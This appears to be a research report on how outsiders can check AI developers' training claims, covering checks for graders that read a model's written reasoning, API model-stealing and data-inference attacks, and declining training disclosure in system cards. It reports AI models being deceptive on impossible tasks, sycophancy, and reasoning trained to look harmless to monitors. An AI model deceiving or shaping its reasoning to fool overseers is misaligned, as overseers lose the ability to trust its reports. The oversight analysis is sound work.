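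1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Checking 100 episodes, as Redwood suggested, would almost certainly have found the Mythos Preview error, which affected 8% of episodes. It would have had only about a 1% chance of finding an error that affected one episode in 10,000, which is roughly the upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6.

| Case | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
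|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (at least) | 2.7% | 93.5% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic's target (below) | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 (below) | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

A sample cannot prove that no rewards depended on the written reasoning. A developer that barely met Anthropic's target could truthfully claim only that fewer than one in 1,000 did.

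The formula assumes that the checker recognises a fault on seeing it. If the checker misses half of them, *f* is effectively halved and the number of checks needed roughly doubles. That hardly matters at 8%, where a hundred checks would still find at least one fault about 98% of the time. But a checker who doesn't know that reasoning is supposed to be hidden from the reward function could look at any number of episodes and report nothing wrong. Redwood thinks poor communication of this kind may have been part of Anthropic's problem.

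The formula also assumes that episodes go wrong independently, but a fault in the code affects many episodes of the same kind. This helps the checker, who can inspect a few episodes from each type of task instead of sampling at random from the whole run. The checker can also sample each stage of training separately. Suppose a fault affects 0.01% of all episodes, all in the last 1% of the run. One in 100 episodes in that part is then faulty, and 300 checks there have a 95% chance of finding one. Redwood recommends extra checks on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. To target checks in these ways, the checker must already know the order of the stages and the list of task types, which are both part of the recipe.

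### Altering the reasoning to see whether the reward changes

Redwood also proposes a check that does not require anyone to read the reward function's input. Someone running the check rewrites the reasoning in a recorded episode, leaves the model's actions and answer unchanged, and runs the reward function on both versions. If the reward does not depend on the reasoning, the two scores should match. A computer can repeat this for thousands of episodes, so the check can cover far more of the training than a person reading samples could.

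When rewriting the reasoning, the tester has to add and remove the kind of sentence a grader might punish, because a grader that reacts only to confessions will give the same score to two innocent versions of a maths solution. Many graders are language models whose scores vary slightly from run to run, which can obscure small effects. OpenAI had this problem when it compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access to the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. Redwood Research notes that two such graders might plausibly disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

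Running more episodes helps if the effect is steady. The random error in an average difference shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes can reveal an effect a tenth of the size. More episodes help much less if the grader reacts strongly to one rare kind of sentence that the tester never thought to include.

Looking at the reward function's input shows whether it received the reasoning, while altering the reasoning shows whether the score depended on it. OpenAI's graders plainly received the reasoning, and the argument is over whether their scores depended on it to any important degree. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its claim would do better to promise that no reward function received the reasoning. That promise is stricter, but outsiders could disprove it by finding a single input that contains the reasoning, without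 having to argue about how small an effect is too small to matter.

### Sincere statements can still be false

These incidents could all have happened without anyone lying. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it was keeping to its practice. Two months later it released a model whose training had departed from that practice in two ways, only one of which it had noticed. OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning and staff who cared about it, but its training still used graders that read the reasoning. A company's statement about its recipe is good evidence of what the company meant to do, but the code that trained the model may have differed from that plan.

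An auditor who accepts such a statement on the developer's word therefore also accepts any mistakes in it, even if the developer is honest. Asking the managers to sign a more solemn version would not have helped, because they would have signed it in good faith. The auditor learns more by asking how many reward inputs someone at the company inspected, who chose them, which training stages they came from, and what the checks had caught before.

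Outsiders know about these errors because the companies looked for them and published what they found. A developer that never looked could make the same claim and have no errors on record. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic had volunteered, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", a presumption that readers of a company's own report cannot check.

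## What outsiders can infer about a secret recipe

An outsider who doubts a company's account of how it trained a model can look for traces of the training in the model itself. Security researchers call methods for finding these traces "attacks" because they mostly worry about competitors using them, but a sceptical customer or regulator could use them too. If an attack recovered the facts behind a safety claim, the developer's secrecy would no longer be an obstacle to assurance.

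*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, found that the vast majority of model-stealing attacks train a substitute to imitate the target's answers. Only a minority try to recover the developer's choices. A good imitation is valuable to a rival, but it doesn't help anyone find out how the developer made the original.

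### Recovering a setting from the finished weights

Wang and Gong (2018) made the first systematic study of such attacks in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*. Their attack applies to methods that choose a model's weights by making this sum as small as possible:

objective = loss + λ × penalty

The loss measures how badly the model fits its training data. The penalty grows with the size of the weights and makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The hyperparameter λ sets the balance between them. Finding a good λ usually means training the model many times with different values, so it can take far more computation than a single training run with λ already known.

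The attack relies on a basic fact of calculus, which is that at a minimum the slope of the objective is zero in every direction. Let b be the list of slopes of the loss, with one entry per weight, and let a be the matching list for the penalty. Then

b + λa = 0

An attacker who knows the weights, the training data and the form of the objective can calculate a and b, which leaves λ as the only unknown. Every weight supplies one equation for it. The equations may disagree slightly, so the attacker uses least squares, a standard way of finding the best compromise:

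estimated λ = −(aᵀa)⁻¹aᵀb

Here aᵀb means multiplying the matching entries of a and b and adding up the results. With a single weight, the formula reduces to −b ÷ a.

Ridge regression, one of the methods Wang and Gong attacked, is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by one weight, w, and the training data are x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 3). The loss is the sum of the squared errors, the penalty is w², and the developer secretly sets λ to 2. The slope of the objective is zero when

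w = 7 ÷ (5 + λ)

where 7 is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 and 5 is 1² + 2². The weight is therefore 7 ÷ 7 = 1. An attacker who knows the data and sees this weight solves the same equation for λ and gets (7 − 5 × 1) ÷ 1 = 2.

On real data, the attack estimated λ for regression methods with a relative error below 10⁻⁴, so an attacker would estimate a true λ of 2 as between 1.9998 and 2.0002. Wang and Gong also recovered λ from small three-layer neural networks.

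They then tried the attack on Amazon Machine Learning, a service that trained models for customers without disclosing the weights or λ. They had a model trained on 3% of a banking dataset, with a tuning service choosing λ. They used 200 queries to work out the model's weights, calculated λ, and paid for a full training run with that value. The whole procedure cost $0.16, compared with $1.02 for having λ chosen on the full data, and the accuracy of the two models differed by less than 1%.

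A service can defend against the attack by rounding the weights before it releases them. Rounding to one decimal place changed the models' test performance by less than 2%. On one dataset, it increased the attack's error by a factor of 10¹¹ for ridge regression. But for LASSO, which uses a different penalty, the error stayed at around 0.1% or less.

### Why the method does not carry over to language models

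Rounding works because it moves the weights away from the minimum, and stopping training early does the same. Suppose the developer in the ridge example stops when the weight is 0.9. The attacker calculates (7 − 5 × 0.9) ÷ 0.9, which is about 2.78. A weight 10% short of the minimum therefore makes the estimate of λ 39% too high. Wang and Gong proved that the error in λ is proportional to the distance from the minimum when that distance is small. In this example, each 0.01 of shortfall adds about 0.07 to the estimate.

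Training for large language models ends well short of a minimum. Developers usually stop pretraining when they have used the planned number of tokens, whatever the slope is. They then train the model further on other data and for other rewards, and the K2 Team also merged the weights of several copies. The final weights do not minimize any single objective, so the equation b + λa = 0 does not hold.

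The attacker also needs the training data, which is one of the main things developers keep secret. If the attacker in the ridge example wrongly believes the data were y = (1, 4), the 7 becomes a 9 and the estimate of λ becomes 4. The attacker would have no way to detect the mistake, because training on those data with λ = 4 also produces a weight of 9 ÷ (5 + 4) = 1. The two recipes produce the same model, so inspecting the model can't show which one the developer used. Wang and Gong noticed that two different algorithms with different settings can also produce identical weights from the same data. Exact matches are much less likely with billions of weights, but a language model's developer also has far more recipes to choose from.

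Even a perfect version of the attack would recover only the balance between loss and penalty, and few safety claims depend on that balance. The attack does not apply to the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples processed before each adjustment), because neither appears in the objective. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how training settings can also leak if someone compromises the software a developer trains with.

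### Measuring the width of a commercial model

Researchers have had more success with a model's width, also called its hidden dimension. A language model converts a prompt into a list of numbers, whose length is the width, and its last layer converts that list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The width is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. Companies often keep the width secret because outsiders could use it to help estimate the size of the whole model.

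All the scores come from this shorter list, so they can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers. If the width were 2, an attacker who had collected two sets of scores could reproduce every later set by adding multiples of those two. To measure the width, the attacker collects sets of scores until every new set is a combination of earlier ones, then counts the sets collected before that point.

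In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reconstructed, with OpenAI's permission, the full set of scores that its models gave to possible next tokens. They used the API, the interface through which other software sends prompts to a model. It returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to tokens) for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five until they had worked out the scores for all of them.

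The researchers measured the widths of two older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2. For under $20, they extracted the entire last layer of both, apart from an ambiguity that no attack on the outputs can remove. They also measured the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that both widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish them.

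Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) developed a very similar attack at the same time and did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but suspected that faulty outputs had inflated the count, and settled on about 4,096 because developers usually pick a power of two. They then inferred that the model probably used around 7 billion weights at a time, because most known models of that width do. This may all be correct, but the later steps rest on what other developers usually do, and the same reasoning would give wrong answers about a company with an unusual recipe.

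OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers saw no obvious way to reach the layer below the last one. Two years later, Khilar (2026) argued in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that inner weights can be impossible to recover from a model's outputs. In one small artificial network, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in an inner layer's weight matrix could change without altering any output. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also left every output the same. Extra queries to such a network would not help, because different versions of it give identical outputs. Whether commercial models have the same property to the same degree remains an open problem.

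### Inferring the data mixture

A data mixture is closer to what safety claims are about. Researchers found that tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are an unexpected source of information about it. Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate what a prompt will cost. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The training code starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text, merges it into one token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The published tokenizer includes the merges in order.

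The order shows which pairs were common. Suppose "th" occurs 20 times on a page of English and 4 times on a page of code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 12 times on a page of code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, and English made up a share *e* of the pages, then

20e + 4(1 − e) ≥ 12(1 − e)

so *e* must be at least two-sevenths, or about 29%. Each merge adds more inequalities of this kind, and together they can leave very little room for error. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used a computer to find the mixture that came closest to satisfying all of them. In tests on known mixtures of ten languages, their estimates of each share were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. With five kinds of mostly English data, such as books, web pages and code, the typical error was about 1.3 points.

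An analysis of commercial tokenizers estimated that 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, up from 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. It also estimated that code made up about 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 58% for that of Anthropic's early Claude models.

These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which can differ greatly from the text used to train the model. Meta had reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, but the estimate from its tokenizer was 23.1%. For Llama 3, Meta took 100,000 merges from OpenAI's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. The added merges appear to come from text that was 48.5% non-English, although Meta said such text made up just over 5% of the model's training data. A company can also prevent this kind of inference by not publishing its tokenizer, as Anthropic did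 with Claude 3.

A newer approach needs only text that the model has written. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, prompt a model with neutral openings, sort its output into categories with a classifier, and correct for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of code as code but also mislabels 20% of web text as code. If it labels 48% of the output as code, the true share *c* satisfies

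0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.48

which gives 40%. The same calculation works for many categories at once.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight open models with published mixtures. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true mixture, so an overlap of 95% means the estimate put 5% of the data in the wrong categories. The overlap was 79% to 95% with six broad categories, 62% to 66% with 17 categories, and 30% for a model trained on 87 programming languages.

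The method assumes that the tester already knows the categories and that the model writes each kind of text much as it appeared in training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may break the second assumption, since their purpose is to change how a model writes. For a closed commercial model, outsiders also have no published mixture to check the estimate against.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can use other methods. *WARP*, a framework published in July 2026, uses only the weights to recover the mixture of domains a model was fine-tuned on. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and searched a large public collection for documents that would have caused a similar change. On a task of classifying news stories, a model trained on those documents scored 80%, compared with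 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. The documents were substitutes with a similar effect, so finding one is not evidence that the developer used it. Both methods require weights, which developers of closed models don't release.

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, suggests that inferred mixtures could give people who assess a closed model's safety a rough profile of its data. If the profile showed hardly any Hindi, for example, they would have a reason to test the model's refusals in Hindi. But it would not show whether the developer had removed documents on nerve agents. The strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues used removed less than a tenth of the documents, and a filter that removes similar proportions from every broad category hardly changes the mixture.

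### Testing whether a model trained on a particular document

Membership inference means trying to find out whether a given document was in a model's training data. It relies on models usually assigning somewhat higher probabilities to text they were trained on. But it is hard to know what probability a model would have assigned to a document without training on it, because some documents are easier to predict than others.

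Many early evaluations of membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a document was in a model's training data, compared documents published before training ended with documents published after. The two groups also differed in topic and style, and classifiers that made no use of the model could tell them apart better than the attacks did. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order except for the insertions, so it gave the researchers a copy of the model trained without the chosen documents,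 which no real investigator has.

Even with this ideal comparison, the standard score identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had been trained on once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data. A refined score identified 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each source of documents raised this to 31.4%. Attacks without a comparison model did little better than chance.

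A test that detects only 3.8% of training documents is even less useful if few of the suspected documents were in the training data. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. The test correctly flags about four and wrongly flags 99, so about 96% of the flagged documents were not in the training data.

Detection works much better for collections. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Repetition also made detection easier. When the researchers inserted the same scientific paper several times, the test began to catch most such papers somewhere between four and eight exposures. After later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained.

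An investigator could challenge a developer's claim about filtering by testing whether the model was trained on particular documents. If the developer said it had removed a certain journal's papers from the training data, testing a few dozen of them might be enough to disprove the claim. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the developer might have missed papers that the investigator did not test.

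To use this test, the most powerful one for checking a secret recipe, the investigator would need the model's log-probabilities, similar papers that were definitely not in the training data, and a comparison model. The comparison model is the hardest to get. When Banaei and colleagues used a run with the same data in a different order, they needed 14 pairs instead of 13. When they used the published version of the model from before the 50-billion-token stage, they needed 87. Producing the better comparison model means repeating the training, which takes the data and most of the rest of the recipe, so the test works best for people who already have the recipe.

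### Which secrets are weak

Some of these secrets are easier to discover than companies' efforts to protect them suggest. OpenAI asked researchers not to publish a number that anyone with $200 and enough skill could have measured. Since trade secret law generally permits this kind of reverse engineering, a developer could hardly argue that showing such a number to an auditor in confidence would put its business at risk.

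But the facts that researchers have recovered most precisely are also among the least valuable. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor build a better one. The data mixture is more valuable. An overlap of 95% means that no category's share is wrong by more than five percentage points. That would be enough to distinguish the K2 Team's web-heavy and instruction-heavy mixtures, whose shares of web text differed by almost 14 points. If that accuracy held for commercial models, outsiders could recover the broad outline of their mixtures too. Nobody has used any of these methods to recover a reward function or a set of demonstrations, the parts of the recipe that most directly affect how an assistant behaves.

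Outsiders can also infer fixed features of a model far more easily than events in its training. A model's width constrains every answer it gives, so a tester can measure the width from almost any prompts. An accident in which the reward function received the model's written reasoning leaves no such trace in every answer. Anthropic had full records of the accident that affected Mythos Preview and still did not know how much it had changed the model. An outsider would have to infer the accident from that change.

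Membership inference is a partial exception, because testers can sometimes detect that a model was trained on a particular set of documents. They have the documents, so they know exactly which text to try, and they can average small effects over many pages. Someone who suspects that a grader read the model's reasoning during training has no equivalent text to try. The order of the training stages is just as hard to infer, because either order could have produced the model's behaviour.

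Even a fixed feature is good evidence only if the developer has not disguised it. Carlini and colleagues showed that a company could make a model look wider than it is by adding weights that hardly affect its answers. They made a model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024. This would take a company little effort, and an outsider relying on the measurement would have no sign of it.

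Outsiders mostly cannot infer the facts about training that matter most for safety, such as what a filter removed and what the reward function received. They can infer a few facts, such as the model's width and perhaps the broad data mixture, but few safety claims rest on those facts alone.

### What the defences cost independent researchers

Companies can block most of these attacks by revealing less through their APIs, but honest researchers use the same features. They need log-probabilities for membership inference, and they use logit bias to steer a model's output or stop it from using certain words. Carlini and colleagues considered removing logit bias, adding noise to the scores and limiting the number of queries, and found that each defence would make the API less useful.

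Finlayson and colleagues gave a particularly good reason to keep these features. The range of scores that a model can produce works like a fingerprint, and it changes when the company retrains the last layer. If the scores change but the range stays the same, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only other parts of the model. An outsider could detect this way that a company had quietly replaced a model after testers approved it. They therefore argued that providers should see this kind of leak as a benefit, since it lets customers check what they are getting.

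A company could restrict its public API and still give auditors full scores by agreement. That would protect its secrets from rivals, but researchers without an agreement would lose one of the few ways to notice an unannounced change themselves.

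## What developers publish about training

Outsiders can learn about training most easily when the developer publishes the details. AI companies already release long documents with their models, but these are mostly about tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and its section on training data and process takes up less than one page.

### How companies came to publish less

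System cards grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to release a page or two with each model, explaining what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. The card included a section on training data, but they accepted that a developer might be unable to describe the data in full. In that case they asked for at least basic details, such as how the data were distributed across the groups.

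Companies used to put much more about training in their research papers. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it published the data mixture: about 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. It also gave the learning rate and the amount of computation. Three years later, OpenAI left all of this out of its report on GPT-4, along with the model's size and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

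### What current documents contain

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a 103-word passage on training data. OpenAI lists its sources as the public internet, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, and says it filters the data for quality, personal information and harmful content. Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeated the passage almost word for word. Apart from the model's name, the main changes were that OpenAI no longer mentioned one of its screening tools and said its filters helped to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content, rather than "prevent" it.

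By September, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the passage had shrunk to one 23-word sentence. That sentence says only that the datasets were diverse and that OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. A paragraph on reinforcement learning is nearly identical in all three cards. It explains that the models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, which is true of almost any reasoning model.

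A company may well repeat a passage because it still uses the same kinds of source, so the repetition isn't evidence of hiding anything. But OpenAI did change the recipe for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI writes in the overview of the model's card that it is better aligned than its predecessor, with improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. The card's section on data and training describes neither change.

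Anthropic writes that it trained Fable 5.1 on "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It described the data for the previous version, Fable 5, in the same words. It also says it removed duplicates, filtered the data with classifiers and followed websites' instructions about crawling. *Behold Mythos!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the number of weights, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed for Mythos 5, Fable 5's twin. When the next version came out in November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) headed its notes on the training part of the model card "The Usual Model Training Summary". Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro listed more kinds of sources and named the type of chip. Like Anthropic, Google didn't disclose how much of the data came from each kind of source.

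The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its open-weight models. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 gives the number of training tokens, the learning rate, the batch sizes and the chip-hours. A month later, the company described the rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. But even DeepSeek did not publish the data mixture. The table compares what these companies wrote about training with what the K2 Team published about its largest model.

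| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | K2 Team's largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | "Diverse datasets" | Four broad kinds | General description | Named, with much of the data released |
| Data mixture | No shares | No shares | No shares | Shares of each source |
| Compute | No figure | No figure | 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 | Enough detail to estimate it |
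| Hyperparameters | None | None | Learning rate, batch sizes and others | Learning rate and others |
| Reward design | General description | General description | Main rewards described | Some exact scores |

The columns for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 cover only the cards' sections on training.

OpenAI can be more specific when the law requires it. In its EU-mandated *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company reported using more than 10 trillion tokens of text. This is the highest of the form's three ranges, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. OpenAI named one public dataset, Common Crawl. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, it listed only types of website, such as patent repositories and government resources.

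The entry on synthetic data is probably the most useful for safety. OpenAI generated some of this data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with unnamed specialised models. It also states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. Since subliminal learning seems to require a shared base model, Astra is less likely to have picked up hidden traits from the three GPT models. The unnamed models are harder to rule out as a source of such traits.

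### Facts in the rest of the card

Some of the most informative facts about training appear in the chapters on tests. In the GPT-5 card, for example, OpenAI explains that it scored the model's replies for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and used the score as a reward. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. Knowing about the reward raises the question of whether the same grader also marked the test, since a model can learn to produce replies that a particular grader scores well. OpenAI's early measurements on real traffic, where sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, are better evidence, though they also depend on how the replies were graded.

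OpenAI also gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. On a test with coding tasks, the model was deceptive 17% of the time, compared with 47% for the earlier o3. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the reward, which determines when a model does better by guessing than by admitting ignorance, as the K2 Team's scores showed.

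In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI warns that two tests of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) used some of the same data as the model's training, so they do not show how it would handle new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts in one set of attack tests came from an attacker model that was not used to generate the training data. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training.

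Readers need facts like these to interpret a score, and it's hard to see what a rival could do with them. But OpenAI mentions them only where it thought to, so readers can't assume that a test without such a warning was independent of the training.

Companies have been even less consistent about disclosing whether they graded a model's written reasoning. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported doing so by accident, in different kinds of document and mostly well after training. DeepSeek did it deliberately and was more direct about it. It wrote in its R1 report that one reward favoured reasoning that stayed in a single language, and that another judged the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmfulness. Readers of that report know to be cautious when R1's reasoning looks harmless, because DeepSeek trained it to look that way.

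### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 index changed many of the criteria and included different companies, so the fall may overstate how much disclosure declined. But companies have consistently disclosed little about training. In 2023, they earned only 20% of the available points on data and 17% on compute, and the 2025 index again listed training data and compute among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

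The 2025 scores also varied widely. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can answer most of the questions and stay in business. But IBM sells to businesses and does not compete at the frontier the way OpenAI does, so OpenAI might lose more by disclosing as much.

### New disclosures about compute and progress

In late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published facts about training that they had previously kept private. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR used the figures to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This helps in judging how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't show what OpenAI filtered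 or rewarded. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without the code and the base models.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Until the company corrected them, outsiders had no good way to find out that they were wrong about this basic fact of the recipe.

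OpenAI has been vaguer about computation for GPT-6 Astra. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, the company said it used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Total computation also depends on how long the chips ran. If 100,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, ten days of training would take about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and 100 days would take ten times as many.

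### Whether readers can tell that a published fact is true

The transparency index gives points for disclosing a fact without testing whether it is true, and readers usually can't test it either. In the EU form, OpenAI names GPTBot as its crawler and says collection began in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the inclusion of pages from older collections, but the form doesn't provide one.

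Detailed figures are easier to check because they have to agree with each other. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip must therefore have performed about 340 trillion operations per second, which is believable because it is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed at ordinary precision. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the chip-hours, each chip would have had to run at more than three times that rated speed, and readers would have had good reason to doubt the report. However, someone inventing the numbers could use the same calculation to make them consistent.

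A fully open release allows much stronger checks. With the K2 Team's files, an outsider could load an intermediate version of a model, measure how well it predicts the data it was trained on next, and compare the result with the training log. Faking a recipe would be difficult because it would have to agree with every version and every log.

But these checks are better at showing that a developer used the published data than that it used nothing else. If a developer also trained on a secret file of 15 million tokens, the file would equal about a millionth of the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, and its effect on the logs would probably be too small to notice. Banaei and colleagues found that documents a model has seen only once are hard to detect, and an outsider would also have to guess what was in the file.

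This limitation is serious because many safety claims about training are claims that something did not happen. Publishing the recipe supports such a claim only if the recipe is complete, and the K2 Team's misplaced credential shows that even a very open developer can overlook something.

Training the model again would be a more direct test, but few readers could afford it. By the same rule of thumb, repeating 50 billion tokens of training for a model with a billion weights, about what Banaei and colleagues did, takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Pretraining a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 30,000 times as many. The new weights might also differ slightly from the originals even if the developer described the recipe accurately, because chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order.

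Openness is still useful. When a developer publishes its data and code, thousands of strangers can look for mistakes, and the developer knows it. If the data is secret, a false statement about it in a system card is much less likely to be caught.

### Why developers withhold, and what a yes or no would give away

Competition is the obvious reason for secrecy, since training recipes can be expensive to develop, as the K2 Team's experiments with data mixtures were. Developers also have safety reasons. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says it has not described all its defences against prompt injection because attackers adapt. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats copying models through distillation as a safety problem too. Distillation means training a model on another model's output, and the copy may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. OpenAI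 presents protecting the exact text of its models' reasoning as important for cybersecurity.

Anthropic also worries about know-how spreading. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in which the company said it had limited Claude's help with developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines. A company that restricts what its model will explain about pretraining is unlikely to publish its own pipeline, and publishing it would be wrong if the know-how is dangerous in careless hands.

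These are good reasons for keeping a data mixture or a list of defences secret. They are much weaker reasons for refusing to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any reward function received the written reasoning. Ten data sources can be mixed in about 4.3 trillion ways if their shares are whole percentages, and a rival who learns the right mixture may save months of experiments. Neither answer to the question about written reasoning would help a rival build a better model. DeepSeek has published its answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published their policies.

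A developer could object that yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot in combination, since 42 well-chosen ones would in principle be enough to identify a single mixture among those 4.3 trillion. Even one answer can be valuable. The K2 Team, for example, did a lot of work to predict whether the web-heavy mixture would win at full size. The reply therefore works best for a short, fixed list of safety questions, most of them about things the developer says it did not do.

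A bare "no" is easy to publish and easy to get wrong, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's grading accidents showed. Developers could also publish how they checked. A statement such as "We inspected 3,000 reward inputs, drawn at random from every stage of reinforcement learning, and none contained the model's reasoning" would reveal almost nothing about the recipe to rivals, though readers would still have to trust that the company had done the inspection.

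## What the law makes developers disclose and lets them withhold

Lawmakers can require developers to disclose facts about training and can fine companies that give false answers. The European Union, California and New York have passed disclosure laws for AI developers. The EU's law covers more of the training recipe than the other two, but developers give nearly all of that information to regulators, who must keep it confidential.

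### What European regulators can ask for

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to write technical documentation about them. Under an annex to the Act, the companies must describe their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. They must also explain where the data came from and how they selected and filtered it, and state how much computation they used. Developers of free and open-source models can skip this documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

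The public has no right to see the documentation. A developer provides it only on request, to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 78 requires officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. It allows a few exceptions, taken from EU trade secret law, such as one for whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

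The public gets only the summary of training content. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is vague partly because the Act's preamble calls for one that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed and that takes account of trade secrets.

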